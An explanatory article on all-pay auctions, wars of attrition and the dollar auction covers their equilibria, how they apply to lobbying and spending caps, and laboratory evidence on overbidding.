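# The all-pay auction as a model of contests, lobbying and technology races

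## What is an all-pay auction, and how do the war of attrition and the dollar auction differ from it?

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its own bid and the highest bidder wins the prize. Economists also call it the first-price all-pay auction, and mainly use it to model contests in which losers cannot recover what they spent. For example, when two firms lobby for one licence or two laboratories race for one patent, the loser has still paid for its lobbyists or research. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) adds political campaigns and job promotions to these uses.

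A bidder that values the prize at v and bids b has a payoff of v − b if it wins and −b if it loses, with ties settled by a random draw. In an ordinary auction, the loser's payoff would be zero. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information* (Amann and Leininger, 1996) describes an ordinary bid as a conditional commitment of resources, since the bidder pays only if it wins, and an all-pay bid as an unconditional one.

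Two well-known games change the payment rule slightly. In a war of attrition, rivals pay to stay in until all but one quit, so that the winner pays only as much as the last rival to leave. In a dollar auction the highest and the second-highest bidder pay their bids and everyone else pays nothing. If A is willing to go to $60, B to $40 and C to $20, A wins in every case, but the payments differ:

| Game | A pays | B pays | C pays |
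|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sealed-bid auction | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| All-pay auction | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| War of attrition | $40 | $40 | $20 |
| Dollar auction | $60 | $40 | $0 |

The table holds the bids fixed. In practice bidders would adjust to the rule they face, and the theory is about how they adjust.

### Two equal bidders

Suppose two bidders each value the prize at $100 and each knows the other's value, a condition called complete information. The usual tool for predicting their bids is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no bidder can gain by changing only its own.

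No pair of fixed bids passes this test. If one bidder offers $40 and the other $30, the lower bidder loses $30 and would do better to bid $41 or nothing. If it bids nothing, the other bidder is overpaying and would do better to cut its bid to $1, which a bid of $2 would then beat. Equal bids are also unstable. At $50 each, a bidder has an even chance of winning $100, so its expected payoff is zero. Bidding one more cent would guarantee the win and a profit of almost $50. At $100 each, both lose $50 on average, and either would prefer to stay out.

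What remains is a mixed strategy, a plan to choose the bid at random from a stated probability distribution. Such a plan can belong to an equilibrium only if every bid it might produce earns the same expected payoff, because a bidder would otherwise drop the worse bids and keep the better ones. This condition is enough to find the distribution. Let G(b) be the probability that the rival bids less than b. A bid of b wins with that probability and costs b in any event, so its expected payoff is

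v × G(b) − b

and this must come to the same number for every bid in use. That number is zero. The lowest bid in use could earn a profit only if the rival often bid equally low, and two bidders who often tied at the same low bid would each prefer to go a cent higher. The lowest bid therefore practically never wins, which means that it has to be zero and earns zero, and all the other bids must earn zero too. Hence

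G(b) = b/v, for bids between 0 and v.

When two bidders both value the prize at $100, each draws a bid from a uniform distribution in equilibrium, so every bid from zero to $100 is equally likely. A bid of $30 wins 30 per cent of the time, which is worth $30 on average, and it costs $30. A bid above $100 wins for certain but loses money. Baye and colleagues show that two equal bidders have no other equilibrium.

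Each bidder's expected payoff is thus zero, the same as from staying out. The average bid is v/2, so the two bids together average v, the full value of the prize. Economists call the ratio of total bids to the prize's value "dissipation", and here dissipation is full on average. The average total stays at v if more bidders with the same value join.

In a single auction, the two bids can add up to anything from zero to 2v, and their sum exceeds v half the time. The higher bid averages two-thirds of v and the lower bid one-third, so with a $100 prize the winner gains about $33 on average and the loser loses about $33.

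### Private values

Few lobbyists choose their budgets by lot, and a model in which they do so may look suspect. It looks less odd once bidders are unsure of each other. Suppose that each bidder knows only its own value, and that the two values are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Amann and Leininger show that this game has a single equilibrium, in which nobody randomises and each bidder offers

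b = v²/2.

To check this, suppose the rival follows the rule. A bid of b then wins if the rival's value is below √(2b), which happens with probability √(2b). The expected payoff is therefore v√(2b) − b, which is highest at b = v²/2. A bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.32, while one with a value of 0.4 bids only 0.08. The weaker bidder bids so little because it will probably lose and must pay its bid either way.

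In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the same two bidders would offer half their values, 0.40 and 0.20. Each bidder's all-pay bid is that bid multiplied by the probability of winning. The seller's expected revenue is 1/3 under both rules. In the all-pay auction, each of the two bids averages 1/6. In the ordinary auction, the higher value averages 2/3 and the winner pays half of it.

That figure is only half of what the prize is worth to the average winner, so private information lets the bidders keep a good part of the value. Bids approach full dissipation as the uncertainty about values vanishes. If each value is the highest of ten uniform draws, so that both values usually lie close to 1, expected bids rise to about 91 per cent of the prize's expected value to the winner. Amann and Leininger prove that, in the limit, the distribution of bids approaches the uniform distribution of the complete-information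 game. One can therefore read the mixed strategy as describing rivals who each pick a definite bid for reasons the other cannot see.

### The war of attrition

*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) describes a game in which each of two players chooses when to concede if the other has not already done so. Players lose more the longer they wait, but at any moment a player does better if the other concedes first. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and economists later applied it to cases such as price wars, in which both firms lose money until one gives in.

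Take two rivals who each value the prize at $100 and pay $1 for every day they stay. One more day is worth exactly its cost if the rival has a 1 per cent chance of quitting on that day. With a lower chance, quitting at once would be better; with a higher one, staying would be. In an equilibrium with randomising, then, each side must quit at a constant rate of 1/v per dollar spent. A constant rate produces an exponential distribution, and the probability that a rival is willing to spend no more than b is

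1 − e^(−b/v).

Vartiainen (2007), in *Comparing Complete Information All-Pay Auctions*, derives this distribution alongside the uniform one for the all-pay auction. A firm that has already lost $90 faces the same choice as on the first day, whether to spend another $1 for a 1 per cent chance of winning $100, so there is no point at which both firms are sure to have stopped.

Each player's expected payoff is again zero, since quitting immediately costs nothing. Both sides pay the amount at which the loser leaves, which averages v/2, so the expected total is v, as in the all-pay auction. The total varies more, however. The contest continues past b only if neither side has quit, which has probability e^(−2b/v). Setting b = v gives e^(−2), so in about 13.5 per cent of contests even the winner pays more than the prize is worth and the total exceeds 2v, which two all-pay bids together never do.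 But the total exceeds v in only 37 per cent of wars of attrition, compared with half of all-pay auctions.

Vartiainen also finds that the equal averages depend on how the cost of a bid grows. When a bid of b costs b² and the prize is worth 1, the two payments total 1.33 on average in the all-pay auction and 1.25 in the war of attrition. In the war of attrition, bidders sometimes have to bid so high that each further unit is very expensive.

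The war of attrition also has equilibria with no fighting. If one side is certain to stay until it has spent at least v, the other can do no better than to concede at once. The determined side then wins without spending anything, so it has no reason to change its plan. Hendricks and colleagues show that pure-strategy equilibria with such unequal roles always exist. Equal bidders in an all-pay auction have no such equilibrium, because a winner facing a bid of zero would still pay its own high bid and would want to lower it. Total spending of v is therefore a prediction about only one of several equilibria in the war of attrition, and the theory gives no firm reason to expect that equilibrium when the rivals have some way of settling who will yield.

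### The dollar auction

Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, turned the all-pay rule into a parlor game with open bidding. The highest bidder wins a dollar, and the two highest bidders both pay their last bids. If the bidding stops with A at 10 cents and B at 25 cents, B pays 25 cents for the dollar and A loses 10 cents. With only two bidders, everyone pays, as in the all-pay auction, but the bids are public and the bidder who is behind can always raise.

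Suppose bids rise in steps of 5 cents. A opens at 5 cents, hoping to gain 95, and B bids 10. A can now quit and lose 5 cents, or bid 15 cents for a possible gain of 85. B soon faces the same kind of choice. Once the bids reach 50 and 55 cents, the auctioneer is sure of a profit. When they reach 95 cents and a dollar, the bidder at 95 cents can quit and lose all of it, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 cents if the other stops. The other must then choose between losing a dollar and bidding $1.10. At every step, the trailing bidder can add 10 cents to its last bid for another chance at the dollar.

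According to Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), Shubik recommended playing with a large crowd at a party "when spirits are high", and reported that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon. These recollections of a parlour game do not measure how often bidding escalates. Paying 10 cents more also makes sense only if the rival is likely enough to stop, and the step-by-step argument for escalation leaves out how likely that is.

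*International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (O'Neill, 1986) solves the dollar auction by assuming that both bidders have a fixed and known amount of money. They cannot collude or threaten each other. They bid in multiples of 5 cents and can raise by as much as they like, but a bidder who would do equally well by bidding or not does not bid. If each has $2.50, the first bidder should open at 60 cents and the other should not bid.

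Reasoning backwards from the budget gives this answer. A bid of $2.50 wins, because nobody can top it. A bidder will add at most 95 cents to its last bid to secure a dollar, so one that has already bid $1.55 would be willing to jump to $2.50. A rival that has bid less than $1.55 will not go to $2.50, because it would have to add at least a dollar, and any smaller raise would provoke the jump. A leading bid of $1.55 therefore effectively wins. The same argument applies 95 cents lower, at 60 cents. A bidder there would be willing to jump to $1.55, and a rival that has bid nothing has no profitable reply. The opening bidder pays 60 cents, wins the dollar and gains 40 cents.

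Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues (2015), in *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, give the general formula. Measure the budget b and the prize s in units of the smallest raise. The opening bid is then

(b − 1) mod (s − 1) + 1,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Here b is 50 and s is 20. Dividing 49 by 19 leaves 11, and adding 1 gives 12 units of 5 cents, or 60 cents.

O'Neill concluded that the dollar auction is "not innately a trap" and that it exploits some irrationality in the bidders. That conclusion depends heavily on the bidders knowing the budgets exactly. If both bidders have $2.85, the formula gives an opening bid of 95 cents, but if both have $2.90, it gives 5 cents. An opener who believes the budgets are $2.90 when they are $2.85 will bid 5 cents, and a better-informed rival can jump to 95 cents and take the prize. Real adversaries seldom know each other's resources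 to within a few per cent. Waniek and colleagues cite a 1992 proof by Gabrielle Demange that, when bidders are unsure of each other's strength, the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation.

The outcome also depends on the bidders' motives. Waniek and colleagues consider a malicious bidder, who cares only about how much the other loses, facing an opponent who follows O'Neill's strategy and suspects nothing. In the $2.50 example, the opponent opens at 60 cents and the malicious bidder bids 65. The opponent then jumps to $1.55, as the strategy prescribes, and the malicious bidder ends the auction by bidding $2.50. The opponent pays $1.55 and wins nothing.

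In *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, Leininger (1989) found new strategies in a version with fixed bidding steps, but confirmed that rational players should not bid against each other. In a more general version, bids can escalate in equilibrium. The players start out firm and drive up the bids, then turn conciliatory and settle at a common level of commitment, which Leininger calls a "draw". Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) explain in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* that one of Leininger's variants has no minimum raise, so bidders can keep topping each other by ever smaller amounts while the price levels off.

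Ødegaard and Zheng themselves remove the budget limit and restore fixed raises. Backward reasoning then has no last step to start from, and jumps cannot scare a rival away. They find an equilibrium of the contest between two leading bidders in which the one behind raises with probability 1 − 2δ/v, where δ is the size of a raise. For a dollar and 5-cent steps this is 90 per cent. A raise costs the trailing bidder 10 cents and brings a 10 per cent chance that the other will stop and leave it the dollar, so it breaks even. This is the war of attrition in 5-cent steps, and the chance of a long fight is about the same: once the bids stand at 5 and 10 cents, the price goes above a dollar in roughly 13.5 per cent of auctions. As in the war of attrition, there is also a peaceful equilibrium, in which somebody bids 5 cents and nobody answers. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that escalation may come from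 the players' failure to coordinate on one of the many equilibria between these extremes. (They let every bidder pay, including those below second place. In *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction* (2022) they show that a third bidder may fall behind and later leap back to the front.)

Shubik conjectured that rational bidders could pay the auctioneer more than a dollar on average. In Ødegaard and Zheng's analysis, no equilibrium produces an average above a dollar, although a single auction can raise well over that amount. Rational bidding can therefore occasionally produce a total of three dollars. If auctions regularly raised that much, the explanation would have to be something the equilibrium leaves out, such as spite, confusion or a reluctance to write off money already spent.

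## How much do unequal rivals spend, and what does this say about lobbying?

Two equal bidders together spend the whole value of the prize on average. But rivals are seldom equal. For example, an incumbent may have more to lose from a political decision than a challenger has to gain. Hillman and Riley (1989) found in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* that such inequality discourages the weaker side and keeps total spending low.

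A difference in value can also represent a difference in ability because, as Baye and colleagues point out, only the ratio of value to cost affects behaviour. A lobbyist who values a favour at 4 and has 40 per cent of the usual costs bids like one with the usual costs who values it at 10.

### Two unequal bidders

Let the stronger bidder value the prize at v₁ and the weaker at v₂, and let both know this. The weaker will never bid more than v₂, so the stronger can win for certain by going just above v₂, for a profit of v₁ − v₂. In equilibrium it earns exactly that on average, and the weaker bidder earns zero. Every bid in use must again give the same expected payoff. If G₁(b) and G₂(b) are the probabilities that the stronger and the weaker bid no more than b, then

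v₁ × G₂(b) − b = v₁ − v₂

v₂ × G₁(b) − b = 0

and therefore, for bids between 0 and v₂,

G₁(b) = b/v₂ and G₂(b) = (v₁ − v₂ + b)/v₁.

The stronger bidder draws its bid from a uniform distribution between 0 and v₂. The weaker bids zero with probability 1 − v₂/v₁ and otherwise draws from the same uniform distribution. Together they spend, on average,

(v₂/2)(1 + v₂/v₁).

Suppose a licence is worth $2 million to one firm and $1 million to another. The stronger firm bids $500,000 on average. The weaker firm stays out half the time and bids $250,000 on average, counting the times it stays out, so total spending averages $750,000. The stronger firm wins three times in four, because it always wins when the weaker firm stays out and wins half the time when the weaker firm bids.

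If the licence were worth $10 million to the stronger firm, it would still bid $500,000 on average, because its bids have to keep the weaker firm indifferent and so depend only on the weaker firm's value. The weaker firm would now stay out nine times in ten, and average total spending would fall to $550,000.

A third firm that values the licence at $800,000 would not bid at all. A bid of $500,000 would beat the strongest firm only half the time, so it would return at most $400,000 on average, and any other bid would also lose money on average. Hillman and Riley used this result to explain why so few parties compete for political favours, and why they spend so little compared with what the favours are worth.

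### Ties among three or more bidders

That equilibrium is unique when the second-highest value lies strictly between the highest and the third-highest. In 1996, Baye and colleagues corrected mistakes that earlier papers had made about ties.

When three or more bidders tie for the highest valuation, there is a continuum of equilibria between the case where they all bid alike and the case where some always stay out. Hillman and Samet claimed in 1987 that only those two cases were possible. Take three bidders who value the prize at 1. One of them can bid zero half the time and otherwise bid above 1/4, while the other two also bid below 1/4. The first then bids about 0.29 on average, and the others about 0.35 each. Any other cut-off between 0 and 1 gives another equilibrium. The average bids add up to 1 in every case, because somebody always wins a prize worth 1 and nobody makes a profit on average.

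When one strong bidder faces several equal weaker ones, total spending varies. Hillman had claimed that only two bidders would be active in this case, and other economists had taken "two-ness" for a general property of political contests. Baye and colleagues show that any number of the weaker bidders may be active. In their 1990 working paper, they suggest this as a reason why an incumbent president often has more than two challengers.

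When three bidders value the prize at 2, 1 and 1, average total spending is 0.75 if only one of the weaker bidders is active. If both are active and bid alike, it falls to (5 − 2√2)/3, or about 0.724. The prize is worth 1 + P to the winner on average, where P is the strong bidder's chance of winning. The strong bidder's expected profit is 1 in every equilibrium, so average total spending must equal P. A second active challenger slightly lowers P, and therefore spending.

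### A contest over regulation

Baye and colleagues apply these results to a regulator who decides how to run a public utility. Several producers lobby for a monopoly, while a consumer group lobbies for a price equal to marginal cost, and the regulator sides with whoever lobbies hardest. A winning producer earns the monopoly profit, T. If the consumers win, they save T and gain H, the benefit from purchases that the monopoly price would have discouraged. The consumer group is therefore the strong bidder, since it values winning at T + H and each producer values it at T. If T and H are both 1 and there are two producers, the values are again 2, 1 and 1.

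Society loses H whenever a producer wins. It also loses any real resources the lobbying uses up, but not bribes, which only move money from one person to another. If all the lobbying is wasteful, total waste is the same in every equilibrium, because the lobbying uses up P and the expected loss from monopoly is 1 − P. The total is therefore always 1, or T in the general case.

If the lobbying consists entirely of bribes, society's only expected loss is from monopoly. This loss is 0.25 when one producer lobbies and 0.276 when both lobby in the same way. Whenever at least part of the spending is a transfer, society does best if a single producer lobbies. A regulator who pockets the bribes also does best in this equilibrium, because total spending is highest.

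### Barring the strongest lobbyist

Politicians cannot openly sell favours, and refunding the losers' campaign contributions would make the sale obvious, so losing lobbyists pay too. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) argue in *Rigging the lobbying process* that, under this rule, a politician who wants the largest contributions may gain by excluding the lobbyist who values the favour most.

Suppose three lobbyists value a favour at 10, 4 and 4. If all three may compete, their total spending averages at most 2.8. If the politician bars the strongest, the other two are evenly matched and their total spending averages 4. The favour then always goes to someone who values it at 4, whereas the strongest lobbyist would have won an open contest about four times in five. Politicians often narrow a field to a few finalists, and the extra spending is a possible reason why the strongest candidate may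 not be among them.

Barring the strongest lobbyist increases average total spending only if the remaining lobbyists are well matched. With values of 10, 4 and 3, barring the strongest would reduce it from 2.8 to about 2.6.

Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, object that the politician need not give the prize to the highest bidder. The politician can instead require the strongest lobbyist to outbid everyone else by a set margin to win. With values of 10 and 4, the margin can be almost 6, the profit the strongest lobbyist would otherwise expect. That lobbyist adds the margin to its usual bid, and the chances of winning stay the same. Average spending rises to almost 8.8, so a politician with this option would never bar the strongest lobbyist.

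Gale and Stegeman also argue that the scheme disguises the sale, because the highest bidder sometimes loses. But the politician has to tell the lobbyists in advance how their contributions will determine the outcome, and a shortlist would be much easier to defend in public.

### Caps on spending

A limit on contributions can have the same effect as barring the favourite. In *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), Che and Gale analyse two lobbyists who may each spend no more than a fixed amount. With values of 10 and 4, their formulas give these averages:

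| Cap on each lobbyist | Stronger lobbyist's chance of winning | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 3.8 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 |

Without a cap, the weaker lobbyist stays out 60 per cent of the time because the stronger can always outbid it. Under a cap of 1.9, the stronger lobbyist loses this advantage, so both spend the full 1.9 and the politician in effect chooses between them at random. An even chance of a prize worth 4 leaves the weaker lobbyist slightly better off than staying out. Caps between 1.4 and 2 raise total spending and caps below 1.4 lower it. A cap between 2 and 4 changes the pattern of bids but not the average total or the chances of winning.

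A low cap can also raise total spending when there are more lobbyists. If a third lobbyist also values the prize at 4, a cap of 1.3 leads all three to spend the full 1.3, for a total of 3.9.

A cap below 2 also means that the lobbyist with the lower value wins half the time. Che and Gale count this as a loss if private values match the benefit to society, but the two may differ. Consumers, for example, tend to leave the lobbying to one another, so their group may bid as if winning were worth less to them than it is. A cap that helps such a group could benefit society even if total spending rises.

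The coin toss assumes a politician with no preference between the lobbyists. Pastine and Pastine (2006) let the politician favour one side's policy and find that tightening a binding cap then always reduces expected contributions.

Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, object that real caps are rarely rigid. After Ehud Barak won the 1999 Israeli election, his party paid a $3.2 million fine for breaking the campaign finance laws. American college sports teams are not allowed to outbid each other for recruits with money, but the University of Oregon spent $3 million on a football locker room. In such cases the cap makes a high bid more expensive without ruling it out.

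Suppose that every dollar above a cap of 1.9 brings a fine of one dollar. The weaker lobbyist is still willing to spend up to 4, but this now allows a bid of only 2.95. The stronger lobbyist can still outbid it, so each side bears the same costs as before and has the same chance of winning. Total costs stay at 2.8 on average, of which about 2.4 goes to the politician and the rest to fines. A cap of this kind reduces contributions, as its supporters would hope, but doesn't reduce the lobbyists' total costs.

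In *Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply*, Che and Gale (2006) accept this result where both lobbyists face the same costs, but show that even a leaky cap can raise total costs if it narrows the gap between the lobbyists. Suppose both value the prize at 4, but the stronger raises money at 40 per cent of the weaker's cost. Without a cap, their costs total 1.6 on average. The dollar-for-dollar fine doesn't change this total, because the stronger lobbyist also raises the money for fines at 40 per cent of the weaker's cost. But a penalty such as prison, which hurts both equally, removes part of the stronger lobbyist's advantage. With a penalty of one unit for every unit above a cap of 1.9, total costs rise to 2.23. Total costs also rise if the stronger lobbyist relies more on money, the weaker relies more on effort, and the cap binds only the stronger.

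Che and Gale's reply concerns total costs, which include the penalties. In the prison example, the bids alone still add up to about 2.8. So, at least in this case, the reply does not restore the original prediction that politicians will collect more money under a cap.

The evidence from American elections is weak. Che and Gale note that real spending on congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, after Congress limited contributions, but much else changed in those years and donors found ways around the limits. The limits also seem to have constrained few donors. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) examines the political action committees through which American firms and unions give money. Only 4 per cent of these committees' contributions to congressional candidates came close to the $10,000 limit, and the average contribution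 was $1,700.

### Why is political spending so low?

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaign spending was then about $200 million, while hundreds of billions of dollars in public spending and regulatory costs were at stake. Ansolabehere and colleagues found the same puzzle in the 2000 elections, for which candidates, parties and organisations raised about $3 billion, while the federal government spent $2 trillion. Defence firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million, compared with procurement contracts of $134 billion.

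Inequality alone can hardly explain such low spending. If a tenth of the value of those contracts was profit, the contributions were about a thousandth of the prize. The formula for two bidders gives spending that low only if the weaker bidder values the prize at about a five-hundredth of what the stronger does. A gap that large is unlikely between rival arms makers. Contributions leave out what firms pay their lobbyists, but those payments would have to be many times larger than the contributions to change this conclusion.

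Hillman and Riley's explanation also depends on the rivals knowing each other's values. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, shows that when values are private, giving one of two equal bidders a slight advantage raises total spending. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the bids total 0.33 on average. Doubling one bidder's range raises the total to 0.43, according to Kirkegaard's formula. But the prize's average value to the winner rises proportionally more, so spending falls from 50 to 41 per cent of that value. Inequality can still help explain why spending is low relative to the stakes, but its effect in this example is modest.

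Ansolabehere and colleagues doubt that most donors are bidding for favours. They compare political giving to charitable giving, which people also do because they care about the cause. Individuals gave about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion, an average of $115 each. Campaign spending showed no trend relative to national income between 1976 and 2000.

They also reviewed nearly 40 studies of how contributions affect votes in Congress. Three-quarters of the estimates were statistically insignificant or had the wrong sign. In their own analysis of the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994, an extra $60,000 from business committees moved a member's score with the US Chamber of Commerce by at most 2 points out of 100, while a change in the member's party moved it by more than 30. When they compared each member only with his or her own record at other times, the effect of money disappeared.

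This is a more serious problem for the model than low spending, because in an all-pay auction the highest bid wins. But lobbyists might also buy things that recorded votes don't show, such as a clause added in committee or a call to a regulator. One of the studies they reviewed also found a large effect in a narrow case. It estimated that in 1985 the sugar industry's $192,000 in contributions saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years.

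Other replies to Tullock keep the contest but change the prize. Leppala, an economist at Cardiff University, argues that much lobbying comes from groups that are not direct rivals. A subsidy for dairy farmers does not rule out one for sugar growers, so neither group has to outbid the other. Hillman and Long (2017), in *The social cost of contestable benefits*, point out that in rich democracies those who seek favours are usually groups acting for all their members. A firm that gets a hundredth of the benefit has little reason to pay for the campaign. They add that researchers lack the data to measure the spending directly, partly because people who seek favours deny it.

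*Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson and colleagues, 2022) considers contests in which spending more improves the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. If a prize ten times as large is worth less than ten times as much to the contestants, they may spend more than the monetary value of a small prize but only a small part of the value of a large one. This would fit Tullock's puzzle, since government decisions involve very large sums.

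In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) model lobbying as help for allies rather than as a sale. Lobbyists supply information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already share their aims, which helps those legislators do more to pursue them. A lobbyist's budget then depends on how much help allied legislators can use, and it does not need to exceed a rival's.

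## Do people in experiments bid as the theory predicts?

In laboratory all-pay auctions, people usually bid more on average than the equilibrium predicts, which economists call overbidding. The excess shrinks with practice and disappears in a few versions of the game. In a single auction, aggregate overdissipation means that the bids add up to more than the prize is worth, and individual overdissipation means that one person bids more than it is worth.

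Aggregate overdissipation, in which bids add up to more than the value of the prize, is compatible with the theory. When two to four equal bidders all follow the same equilibrium strategy, it occurs in 44 to 50 per cent of auctions. Total bids contradict the theory only if they exceed the prize's value on average. Individual overdissipation, in which a single bid exceeds that value, never occurs in equilibrium.

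### Sixty rounds with four equal bidders

Lugovskyy, Puzzello and Tucker (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Overdissipation in the All Pay Auction*, tested whether long practice removes overbidding. At a New Zealand university, 144 students bid in groups of four for a prize of 1,000 francs, an experimental currency later exchanged for dollars. They played 60 rounds and saw all four bids after each round. A third of the students joined a new group every round, a third stayed in the same group, and a third stayed in the same group and could bid as little as −1,000 francs.

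The version with negative bids tested whether people overbid because they find it unnatural to bid zero and sit out. In this version, a bid of −1,000 paid the bidder 1,000 francs for certain, and the equilibrium bids lay between −1,000 and zero. The table adds 1,000 to each of these bids, so the predicted average total is 1,000 in every column.

| Rounds | Changing groups | Fixed groups | Fixed groups, negative bids allowed |
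|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2,146 | 1,769 | 1,631 |
| 11–20 | 1,652 | 1,368 | 1,400 |
| 21–30 | 1,607 | 1,421 | 1,237 |
| 31–40 | 1,228 | 1,247 | 1,110 |
| 41–50 | 1,331 | 1,273 | 1,214 |
| 51–60 | 1,248 | 1,158 | 998 |

With changing groups, total bids exceeded the prize in 88 per cent of auctions in the first ten rounds and 58 per cent in the last ten. With fixed groups, the share fell from 74 to 51 per cent. The 51 per cent is almost the equilibrium rate, but the average total was still 16 per cent higher than the theory predicts.

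Members of a fixed group could collude by all bidding zero. They bid zero somewhat more often than students in changing groups (31 per cent of the time versus 24 per cent), but their total bids were significantly lower only in the first ten rounds.

The average total reached the prediction only in the version with negative bids. This is weak evidence that people dislike bidding zero, because the total was still 1,214 in the preceding ten rounds, and the difference from ordinary fixed groups over the whole experiment was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). These students also started with 5,000 francs instead of 65,000, which may have made them more careful.

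In the experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues, some students kept bidding more than the prize was worth throughout the 60 rounds, in all three versions, so practice does not always end such bids. In an earlier experiment by Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006), they had stopped after the fifth of ten rounds, which suggested that they were beginners' mistakes.

### The number of bidders and prizes

Davis and Reilly (1998) had already found that groups of four spent more than the prize was worth, and that experience reduced the excess without removing it. In the same year, Potters, de Vries and van Winden found no such excess in their experiment. Lugovskyy and colleagues point to three unusual features of its design: each auction had only two bidders, they played 30 rounds rather than Davis and Reilly's 15, and in each round they received only slightly more money than the prize was worth.

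The number of rounds can hardly be the main reason, since Lugovskyy's changing groups still spent 1,607 on average in rounds 21 to 30. The remaining possible reasons are the number of bidders and the limited money. Ernst and Thöni (2013) also found no overbidding in one of their two-bidder versions.

In *Prize Scarcity and Bidding Behavior in All-Pay Contests with Multiple Prizes*, Allison, Lepore and Shafran (2016) also varied the number of prizes. Their 138 Californian students played 40 rounds with changing opponents. The researchers chose the prizes so that the equilibrium bid averaged 267 in every version. Three bidders competing for one prize of 800 bid 341 on average, and six bidders competing for two prizes of 800 bid 354. But when three bidders competed for two prizes of 400, the average was 205. Allison and colleagues conclude that people overbid when prizes are scarce relative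 to the number of bidders.

Overbidding was expensive. Four students in the groups of six bid almost nothing in all 40 rounds and kept their $20, while the average student in those groups left with $15.11.

### Unequal bidders and caps

In theory, a cap on bids can raise total spending by encouraging the weaker bidder, and a rule that favours the weaker bidder in a tie can raise it further. Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022), in *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, tested both predictions with 240 participants in Bonn. The stronger bidder valued the prize at 180 and the weaker at 60. These are the average totals once people had had ten rounds to learn their role:

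| Cap on each bid | Weaker bidder's chance of winning a tie | Predicted total | Observed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (too high to matter) | 1/2 | 40.0 | 45.7 |
| 29 | 1/2 | 58.0 | 45.4 |
| 53 | 1/2 | 40.0 | 52.8 |
| 53 | 5/6 | 80.3 | 51.9 |
| 53 | 1 | 68.6 | 58.2 |

The cap of 29 raised the weaker bidders' average bid from 12.4 to 20.2, but the stronger bidders cut theirs from 33.3 to 25.2, and the total did not change. In equilibrium both sides bid the full 29, so any departure lowers the total. Weaker bidders departed often, bidding zero 22 per cent of the time. Only the version in which the weaker bidder won every tie raised clearly more than the auction without an effective cap.

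Stronger bidders also bid zero surprisingly often, although almost any small bid would have earned them more. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues suggest that people think only a step or two ahead. Suppose the cap is 53, the weaker bidder wins five ties in six, and the stronger bidder expects a bid of 53. Matching it would cost 53 for a one-in-six chance of winning 180, which is worth 30 on average, so the stronger bidder bids zero. But the weaker bidder does not always bid 53. This account fits the zero bids, but it is flexible, because its predictions depend on what one assumes about people who do not think ahead at all.

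### Wars of attrition

Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2010), in *Less Fighting than Expected*, compared all-pay auctions with wars of attrition. People overbid in the all-pay auctions, as usual, but in the wars of attrition they consistently gave up earlier than the equilibrium predicts.

A general taste for fighting would have raised spending in both games. One possible reason for the difference is that people are unwilling to spend more than the prize is worth. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium of the war of attrition, 37 per cent of players are prepared to spend more than that, so this limit would lower average spending there but not in the all-pay auction. Some pairs may also have been moving towards the equilibria in which one side yields at once.

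### Why do people overbid?

Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998) explain overbidding by decision error. In their model, people choose better bids more often than worse ones, but do not always choose the best. In the extreme case, a person bids completely at random between zero and the value of the prize, and so bids half the prize on average. With two equal bidders, this is the equilibrium strategy, so errors of this kind would not raise the average bid, which fits the result of Potters and colleagues. With four bidders, the equilibrium bid averages only a quarter of the prize, so bidding at random would double the average.

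The same comparison works for the other experiments with equal bidders:

| Experiment | Equilibrium average bid | Random average bid | Observed average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison: three bidders, one prize of 800 | 267 | 400 | 341 |
| Allison: six bidders, two prizes of 800 | 267 | 400 | 354 |
| Allison: three bidders, two prizes of 400 | 267 | 200 | 205 |
| Lugovskyy: changing groups, rounds 1–10 | 250 | 500 | 537 |
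| Lugovskyy: changing groups, rounds 51–60 | 250 | 500 | 312 |

In every case people's bids departed from the equilibrium toward random bidding, even where this meant bidding too little. In the early rounds of Lugovskyy's experiment, however, bids were higher than random bidding would produce, so something else must have pushed them up.

Evidence on spending limits also supports decision error, though it comes from Tullock contests, in which the highest bidder does not always win. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) describes an experiment in which four people competed for a prize of 120 and the equilibrium bid was 22.5. Those who could spend up to 60 bid 29.3 on average, and those who could spend only 40 bid 21.0. Random bidding would have averaged 30 and 20, respectively. The larger allowance also made people richer, which may itself have affected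 their bids.

Two findings count against decision error as the whole explanation. Decision error implies that overdissipation should grow with the number of bidders, but Gneezy and Smorodinsky compared groups of four to twelve and found no such effect in the later rounds. Random mistakes should also spread bids out, but people bid close to zero or close to the full value far more often than predicted. In Allison's groups of three with one prize, 17 per cent of bids were within 5 per cent of the prize's value, against a predicted 3 per cent.

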